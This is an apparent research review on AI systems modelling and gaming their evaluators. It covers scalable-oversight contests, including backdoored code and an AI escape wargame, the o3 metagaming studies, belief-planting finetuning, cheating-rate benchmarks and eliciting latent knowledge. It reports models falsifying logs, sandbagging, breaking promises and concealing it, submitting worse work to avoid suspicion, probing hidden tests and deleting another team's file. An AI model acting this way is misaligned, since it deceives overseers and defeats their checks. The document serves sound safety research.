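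Wang and Huang mostly treat the dimensions as separate, though they acknowledge that careful reasoning might improve several at once, which would reduce the distortion. Their main result also assumes that the evaluator is accurate about whatever it scores, so the system can neglect work but can't fake it. They only conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start spending effort on making its work harder to judge.

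### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that every tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that a constant fraction α of the pairs of tools each add another, because the system can combine the two tools well or badly. With T tools there are then at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Designers who check five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless the number of dimensions checked grows with the square of the number of tools.

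From this, they conclude that gaming gets worse without limit. That would require the loss to rise whenever coverage falls. They take this from their main result, which shows only that there is some loss. The three-dimensional example is a counterexample, since the loss is largest with one dimension scored and zero with none. If we extend the example to many equal dimensions and keep λ at 0.5, the loss peaks at 5.7% when the evaluator covers a third of them, then falls to 3.5% at 10% coverage and about 0.5% at 1%.

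Their worry seems better founded for a strongly score-driven system. At λ = 0.9, the loss keeps growing until coverage falls to about 9%, at which point the loss exceeds 40%.

The number of dimensions may not grow so quickly, either. If each new tool interacts with only a few others, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools. Designers might also check the end result instead of every interaction. In the billing example, testing whether customers receive correct invoices would cover many combinations of tools at once.

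Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator is. But in their own model, the rewards for all the scored dimensions add up to a single number. Wahi points out that one score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. The score must respond correctly to each quality, which designers may find difficult to arrange for reasons unrelated to how many numbers the evaluator reports.

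### Comparing rates of growth

Whether an evaluator keeps pace depends on how fast it improves relative to the optimizer, and the answer can depend on the standard used. Suppose designers halve the original evaluator's 500 errors while the imperfect modeller halves its rate of false alarms. This halves the damage, because the modeller now exploits 200 errors instead of 400. But about 80% of its attempts are still right, so deterring it takes almost the same penalty as before.

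Engels and colleagues measured such rates with contests in which one language model tried to get past oversight and another tried to stop the first. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The overseer therefore has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and a 1 in 11 chance when it is 400 points behind.

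They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the rising section shows how much a gain in general capability helps in each role. If both sides' general ratings grow at the same rate, the side with the steeper slope gradually pulls ahead.

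The games were Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer; Debate, in which a judge chooses between two debaters; Backdoor Code, in which one model hides a malfunction in a program and another looks for it; and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

| Game | Which side gained more from general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
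|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseers; debaters stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Attackers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers; attackers stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general capability than the models they oversaw did. Even in Backdoor Code, where stronger attackers were better at making a backdoor work, their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the reviewer. These slopes do not suggest that deception naturally improves faster than detection.

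The success rates are much less encouraging, even though they assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps helps only up to a point. For a system 500 general points and 300 playing points ahead of its first overseer, with equal slopes of 1, the paper's formula gives a success rate of 15% with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

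However, the models' general ratings in the experiments spanned only 274 points, so the 400-point figures are extrapolations. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. The researchers also told the models to deceive, so the results are weak evidence of how a system that had learned to deceive during training would behave.

Gaming may not be worthwhile even if the overseer rarely catches it. Under the rating formula, a system 400 playing points ahead of its overseer wins ten contests for every one it loses, so gaming is not worthwhile if the penalty for being caught is more than ten times the gain from one success. At 800 points, the penalty would have to be more than a hundred times the gain. The required penalty grows tenfold with every 400 points, but to keep it constant, the overseer only has to stop the gap from widening.

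This reasoning does not help with an AI that escapes, because nobody can penalise it afterwards. Engels and colleagues therefore also consider how the risk accumulates if developers repeat the oversight process and any failure is permanent. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance that developers are still in control falls below half after seven rounds.

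## What happens when AI systems model their evaluators

In their contests, Engels and colleagues told one side to deceive the other. A model in ordinary training gets scores but no such instruction, and it may or may not come to represent whatever produces those scores. One of the most detailed records of a model doing so comes from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### Written reasoning about graders

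In OpenAI's metagaming study of March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested versions of o3 saved at different points during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve capability and came before any safety training. They used alignment tests from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Over that stretch, the share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training tasks included no alignment tests.

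The model never called a capability test an alignment test, so it had not simply picked up a habit of calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming as a whole, which includes reasoning about any outside feedback or oversight, rose on both kinds of test.

In the Log Falsification test, the model records values that exceed a required threshold and can avoid penalties by falsifying the logs. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily across checkpoints, while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same. This suggests that later checkpoints don't mention graders more often just because they write more.

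In a second, more telling comparison, the researchers tested for deliberate underperformance. They told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased a good deal over training. When a score below the threshold would block release instead, the increase disappeared. Both versions mentioned an evaluation, so the mention alone can't explain the difference. The model reasoned more about the evaluation when it had something to gain by underperforming.

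Some of this reasoning was hard to spot, and a search for obvious words like "grader" would have missed much of it. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it, and the researchers found these terms only through extensive manual reading. The model also wrote "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely for things related to deception or evaluation.

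The effect on the model's conduct is less clear. In one test, the model is asked to fill in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned about more kinds of oversight and considered more guesses about what would earn reward. Its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell, with no significant net change. In many of the other tests, misaligned actions became more common or stayed common.

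The study shows evaluator modelling, since the model described graders and sometimes searched its files for one. It is weaker evidence about how the modelling affected the model's behaviour. The researchers could not tell why the model took a misaligned action from the reasoning that came before it, and successful gaming of the training tasks stayed very rare. Training may have reinforced talk about graders without making much of the model's behaviour depend on it.

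Such talk is also rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding system Codex, and in about 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures come from different models and count different things, and both include only reasoning that a model wrote down. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use.

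### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure how a model's beliefs about its grader affect its actions. Observation alone can't measure this well, because a model that serves the developers and a model that serves the grader act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

The obvious experiment, telling the model in its instructions that the grader wants something the user doesn't, may not show which of them the model is trying to please. A capable model may suspect a test and side with the user to please a grader. In transcripts that the researchers picked by hand, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

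The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model with a contrastive version of synthetic document finetuning. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model to predict invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treat some claim as true. Afterwards, the model tends to act as though it had learned the claim during ordinary training.

1. Choose two behaviours that exclude each other and are equally good. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
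2. Choose two authorities, one of which is usually the grader. The other may be the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law.
3. Describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. Have a language model extract facts from the description and expand them into roughly 4,600 documents for each authority.
4. Finetune a copy of the model on these documents.
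5. Finetune a second copy on documents in which the two authorities have swapped preferences.
6. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities like. If they also described how AI models respond to those preferences, the finetuned model could just imitate those models.

The researchers included the second authority because of a problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favored comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, so the researchers set the grader against the users to block that inference.

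Write R(G, D) for the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers G and the other authority prefers D. The contrastive gap is then

R(comprehensions, loops) − R(loops, comprehensions).

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of tasks and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model follows the other authority over the grader. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight.

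For most comparisons the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. This stops gaps from looking small just because a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5.

The design is useful here because it separates evaluator modelling from blind selection. Both copies come from the same checkpoint, so they have the same reward history, and neither earns any reward for how it responds to the documents. A habit fixed by past rewards would show up equally in both, so any difference in their behaviour comes from what they now believe.

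The method still had to be tested on models whose loyalties were known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it mostly did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, and the user version did favour the grader less than the original had. Still, the result suggests that changes between versions of a model are more reliable than the exact size of any one gap.

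### What the o3 checkpoints did

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority opposed it. When neither authority was the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little. This helps rule out the possibility that the later checkpoint had only become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authorities in general, since either change should have shown up in the other pairs too. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.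 The researchers do not know why.

How a program builds a list matters little, so the experiment was repeated with honesty. In the test about promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that the task requires it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

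| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. On Log Falsification, the gap was also small in the early checkpoint and large in the late one.

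In one of the late checkpoint's transcripts, again picked by hand, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure whether or not the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it should therefore finish the task. It made the promise, called the tool anyway, and did not tell the user.

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before seeing any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore had almost no effect on the rate, though learning that it rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The simplest explanation is that the model already assumed the grader rewarded completion. The documents may also have affected the rate regardless of which behavior they said the grader rewards, because they all discuss honesty and promises. On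 the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate well below its starting level.

These results partly support and partly weaken the argument that improvements only change the game. A model this sensitive to its grader will break a promise its developers want it to keep. But the same model kept its promise about nine times in ten once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A better evaluator therefore improves such a model's behaviour, as long as the model believes the evaluator is better and expects to be judged by it. That leaves the cases Cotra worries about, in which the model thinks the evaluator is mistaken, blind or absent.

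### From gaming to modelling

A model can also learn a narrow way to game its evaluator, such as always marking difficult tests as skipped, without responding more generally to what the evaluator rewards. To see whether this kind of training stays narrow, Højmark and colleagues compared the original versions of two models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to game their tests.

When models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That choice has nothing to do with the tricks the models had learned. Gaming could begin as blind selection, but rewarding it seems to make models more attentive to graders in general. The size of the effect varies widely between these two models, and two are too few to explain why.

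These numbers may not hold for the AI systems people use. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The beliefs were false and planted. On some tasks the finetuned models seldom recalled them, which probably makes the gaps too small. The honesty documents described situations much like the test, which may have made those gaps larger than they would be elsewhere. Some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could also have favoured one authority. The method measures what a model does after training on thousands of documents about its grader's tastes, rather than how often it would think about the grader unprompted.

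On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Counting only written reasoning would therefore probably miss some of the behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues collect published reports of similar signs in other developers' models. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signatures of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training tasks that were easy to game from those that were hard to game, and that this distinction grew over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned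 less reward. This is good evidence of evaluator modelling because some of the model's reward depended on that representation.

A single episode can also be hard to explain unless the AI system was modelling its evaluator. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Since no grader rewards a lower score as such, the choice makes sense only if the model expected someone to look at the score and draw conclusions from it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to METR that revealed information about a task's hidden tests, gathering knowledge about the evaluator before using it.

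### When developers improve the evaluator

If models do what they expect the evaluator to reward, developers can try rewarding the right thing more consistently. OpenAI did something like this when it gave o3 safety training after capability training. The OpenAI study compared the last checkpoint from capability training with the released model, and each of three tests gave a different result.

On Log Falsification, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. On a programming task impossible to complete as specified, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI describes that last result as rare.

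The change on Log Falsification is a great success when judged by the damage done, but its cause is less clear. The model may have learned to report honestly for its own sake, or it may have learned what this sort of test rewards and stopped writing about it. OpenAI has not yet been able to tell which explanation is right, and the two would lead to different behaviour in a situation that doesn't look like a test.

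Højmark and colleagues give a general reason to expect this difficulty. When a model learns a bad habit that coincides with good behaviour in training, the usual remedy is to add training tasks in which the habit and good behaviour differ. But a model that aims for whatever the grader rewards, and correctly predicts what that will be in the new tasks, will score as well on them as a model that shares the developers' aims. Training then has nothing to penalise, and may only teach the model what the grader rewards in one more setting. They cite earlier work on safety training from the same group, which found that the training generalised significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this evidence preliminary.

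Repeatedly retraining the evaluator has produced more encouraging results. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using AlpacaFarm, which simulates training on human feedback. After each round of training, they collected new preferences on the language model's latest answers and retrained the reward model. They were looking for overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

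Overoptimization tended to shrink from one round to the next, because the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the gains in quality also shrank. The results also depended on where the language model started each round. Restarting from the original model was reliable, though it limited how far training could go. With other starting points, a model that had overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover, even when trained against a better reward model.

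The gap can narrow over time if the evaluator is continually improved. But this result is about blind selection. The language model didn't have to represent the reward model, since its bad habits could spread simply by scoring well. This also helps explain the failures to recover, because a habit can persist after the scoring error that first reinforced it is gone. A model that understood the retraining schedule might behave differently, but the experiment doesn't test that.

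An evaluator that starts out more accurate may also lose its advantage during training. Reward models that reason before scoring had an advantage that faded once a language model was optimized against them. Blind selection is again enough to cause this. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to accuracy on the answers that training eventually produces.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the evaluator at the same time as the system it judges. One model writes a text or a program. A second model, the critic, predicts its most likely flaw, such as a false statement or an input the program can't handle. A separate validator then checks whether that flaw is real. The critic learns to find real flaws, while the first model learns to produce work in which the critic can't find any.

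Continuing to train the critic worked better than keeping it fixed. It also improved the accuracy of texts and the correctness of programs more than methods that tried to check everything or relied on an ordinary reward model. A fixed critic probably does worse because it keeps looking for the flaws it was good at finding at the start, whereas a critic in training can learn to find the writer's new ones. This is the fairest of these comparisons between fixed and continual improvement, and continual improvement did better. As with the retrained reward models, blind selection is enough to explain what the writer learned. The validator stayed fixed, so the approach relies on tasks in which someone can reliably check a flaw once the critic has named it.

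Developers could also train models directly not to reason about the grader, but penalizing visible bad reasoning can lead models to hide it. For now, OpenAI is using the reasoning its models still write down as a reference for checking other ways of detecting metagaming.

### How often current models cheat

Most experiments so far have used unfinished or deliberately altered models. There are now several independent measurements of finished models, and in the most recent ones some models cheated very little.

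In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated at least sometimes and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

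AISI counted anything that broke the rules of a test or went beyond its scope, and the methods it found differ in how strongly they suggest evaluator modelling. A model can search the internet for a published solution without modelling its evaluator, as with the Qwen Team's coding model. Probing the evaluation software for leaked answers is much closer to evaluator modelling, because the model has to suppose that the software exists and may contain them. In one case, AISI had made a task impossible by setting it up wrongly. The model kept trying, wrote code to reach internet services outside AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. That looks more like persistence than like either modelling or blind selection.

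Newer models did better in a larger comparison from December. The comparison, which several news outlets covered, comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in them. Its test of gaming covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the model should respect.

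| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the results.

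These rates are evidence against the idea that gaming automatically grows with capability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least. Rates also varied enormously among models available at about the same time, which suggests that much depends on how developers train their models. In July, AISI similarly attributed cheating largely to particular training techniques, including alignment training, and not to capability alone.

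The two sets of figures come from different kinds of tasks, so they don't show that cheating fell from about 13% to 1% in five months. AISI set hacking tasks, in which breaking into things is the assignment, while Gray Swan used ordinary work. Gray Swan also compared different models at a single point in time, so its figures alone can't show a trend.

Each rate is also a mean over 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show how the cheating was distributed among them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 20% of its runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

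A cheating rate is also not enough to establish how the cheating comes about. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It could have done so because it expected nobody to check, because training had rewarded similar shortcuts, or because it didn't notice that anyone needed the file. The Gray Swan rates alone are therefore not evidence of either evaluator modelling or blind selection.

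A model that recognised a test and behaved well for that reason would also produce low rates. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising them, but it could still notice that a situation looks staged.

In a tentative result, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time when a line in the task announced a test, and 34% of the time without that line. If the model behaves in real use as it did without the line, a test that it recognised would understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

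The model's behaviour depended on what it had reason to believe about being tested, which fits evaluator modelling but does not establish it. The line might also change what the model thinks the user wants, since a shortcut that is acceptable in everyday work may defeat the purpose of a test. Højmark and colleagues met the same confusion between authorities in their early trials, and their remedy would help here. A second version of the line could announce a test that rewards finishing by any means, and a model trying to please the evaluator should then cheat more. The Gray Swan rate of 4.1% for the same model is lower than both figures, so the tasks must differ a lot, and neither result can be used to correct the other.

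The evidence for less cheating is therefore strong within the tests and much weaker, though still useful, outside them. If test recognition alone explained the differences between the models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to be very bad at recognising tests or unaffected by recognising them. It seems more likely that some developers have also made their models less inclined to cheat.

Low rates for an agent working alone may not carry over to groups of agents either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Even agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat, and among those that saw an accepted cheat the figure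 was 94%. (The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working as a group.)

Some of these experiments changed only the label on the teammate's cheat, much as contrastive finetuning changes only what a model believes about its grader. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", whereas 34% cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The drop shows that agents considered what the evaluator would accept, which is a simple form of evaluator modelling. The agents that cheated despite evidence that it wouldn't work look more like imitators.

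Agents also kept cheating after the example was gone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An evaluator that catches a cheat can therefore still fail to stop it from spreading if other agents can read the rejected work.

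## Why correct scores may not single out honesty

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a system that modelled its evaluator perfectly beat an honest one by exploiting the evaluator's errors. If the designers fix all of those errors, both systems score 10,000 and give the same answer to every question. Because training acts on scores, equal scores provide no basis for producing the honest system rather than the other. The two can still give different answers later, on questions that the evaluator would get wrong.

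### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and machines to protect a diamond from thieves. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

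Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still on its pedestal. Designers could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this because a sophisticated enough plan may still fool the cameras, and because people would be in an arms race with their own security system.

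The designers would rather ask the system what happened. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen and the theft, since these determine what the camera shows. They therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI operates the vault and people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases people can't judge.

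Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. People are right in the easy cases, so the two reporters get identical scores. When a thief fools the camera, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

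The human simulator models its evaluator, but it may just be the rule that training happened to find, without "playing the training game" in Cotra's sense. If people make a predictable mistake in the training data, the simulator no longer ties with the translator but scores higher, because it copies the mistake.

### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues then improve the training, and reject each strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They set this standard because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy can fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

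One strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label each example with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer answers wrongly and scores lower. But a more thorough simulator could check all one hundred. It would match the translator's answers throughout training but still miss an attack that depended on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

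AI assistants could help people learn such facts, and Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods make these assistants honest and effective. But training a network to predict the world may still be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. With similar compute, the predictor may therefore capture facts that people and their assistants don't know, and a reporter could pass every test by simulating the best-informed people available. Cotra's series of ever better-informed judges has the same weakness.

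In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, invited other people's ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes several that start from two situations that look the same on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator must give the same answer in both, while the translator's answers differ. Designers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

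However, a simulator can vary its answers without making them more honest. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the video. If a person would put the chance of a theft at 5%, the simulator reports a theft in about 5% of such cases, whether or not a theft occurred in those cases.

Better proposals reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state, because random answers are hard to use. To defeat the best of these, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that a reporter could easily hide information in details nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the Moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that required it. Christiano had estimated perhaps a 50% chance that some method works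 even in the worst case.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

Because a list of failed strategies can't rule out a better one, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) look for a general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They conclude that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

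They state the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show how chance events, decisions and scores affect one another. An arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow into a decision means whoever decides can see the variable the arrow comes from. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, Y, influences the readings for temperature, rain and wind, and the AI sees these readings before it gives its answer, D. The developers have no direct measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the score. An evaluator makes its own best guess, E, and the score is 1 if D equals E and 0 otherwise.

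The reports may start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge may jam. Each such change gives the diagram a new set of probabilities, which Friedl and colleagues call a distribution. They call an agent robustly capable if its answers earn the highest possible expected score under every distribution.

An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely given what it has observed. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally give an honest answer that is wrong.

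The paper's positive result is that these two properties coincide for a capable enough agent. Suppose the agent's observations always determine the value of Y. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that the agent must have a nearly correct model of its environment if it does nearly as well as possible under every change of circumstances. Such a model gives the true value a probability above one half, so the agent's best guess is always right and its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers also gives a less capable agent an incentive to be honest, because reporting its best guess gives it the highest average reward. This incentive can remain even when the evaluator makes mistakes, if nobody can predict them.

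So correct feedback does reward honesty. The difficulty is that it rewards something else equally. The impossibility theorem has four conditions.

1. The score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on any distribution that training covers.
3. It does make a mistake on at least one distribution that training leaves out.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

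Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator. The evaluator is right on every training distribution, so the same answers are best for both goals there. An agent that agrees with the evaluator as well as possible on all distributions, including those left out of training, earns the highest possible score in training. The strategy does not distinguish between agents with that score, so it may produce this one. On the distribution where the evaluator is mistaken, this agent gives the mistaken answer.

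The model also rests on simplifying assumptions. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and questions refer to these variables unambiguously and concern only their values. The agent is never wrong about what it observes, and it uses its model optimally. The evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it lacks information, which Friedl and colleagues admit is too optimistic. Dropping these assumptions would mostly make honesty harder to define or to train, so the assumptions do little to weaken the negative result.

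The positive result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one score, provided that the best way of answering depends on the circumstances and that the answer affects the score directly, rather than by first changing something else in the world. It also covers only observations that have some chance of occurring.

The impossibility proof relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that training could produce any agent with a perfect score. It follows almost immediately that training could produce a bad one. Indifference is a stronger condition than depending only on behaviour, the phrase in the paper's summary. A training procedure that uses only scores for behaviour can still regularly arrive at one kind of solution because of how the network is built or what it learned earlier. If the developers knew this, the procedure would no longer be indifferent in the paper's sense.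 The theorem is therefore about what developers can guarantee given what they know, and does not predict what training will usually do.

### Two different failures

Friedl and colleagues also prove a theorem about evaluators that do make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, because an honest agent would lose score wherever the evaluator is wrong. (This theorem needs the same conditions on the diagram as the positive result.)

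The two theorems correspond to failures that are easy to confuse. Developers may score answers incorrectly, so that training pushes a capable system away from honesty. Or they may score everything correctly and still not know why the system behaves well. A better evaluator can fix the first failure, which is a substantial improvement because dishonesty is then only as good a strategy as honesty, not a better one. More accuracy on the training questions can't fix the second failure, because the evaluator already makes no errors on them.

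Making the evaluator right in more situations would help. If it were right in all of them, as a program that checks mathematical proofs may be, the third condition of the impossibility theorem would not hold. A system that simulated the evaluator would then never give a wrong answer.

The second failure matters because motives affect what a system does in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that systems that behave identically in training can behave radically differently after release. A system that wants a high score on each task, one that wants long-run power and one with a collection of narrow habits might all cheat on the same tests in training. After release, only the one that wants power would have a reason to disable oversight to keep power. OpenAI faces a milder version of this problem because it has not been able to explain why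 o3 improved on Log Falsification.

### Ways around the theorem

Certainty is a demanding standard. A strategy that produced an honest system in all but one of a million training runs wouldn't meet it, though many developers would be delighted with that strategy. The theorem gives no probabilities, so it doesn't exclude such a strategy. But developers would need evidence that the probability of failure was that low, and they can't get it from tests on which both kinds of system give the same answers.

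Developers could also look inside the system. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite research in which signals from a language model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. Such methods may be harder to fool than tests of behaviour because, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) suggests, a system can choose its words but has little deliberate control over how its low-level computations look to an outside instrument. The instruments can still be unreliable, and training against them can accidentally produce a system that exploits their flaws, as happened with the weaker lie detectors in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

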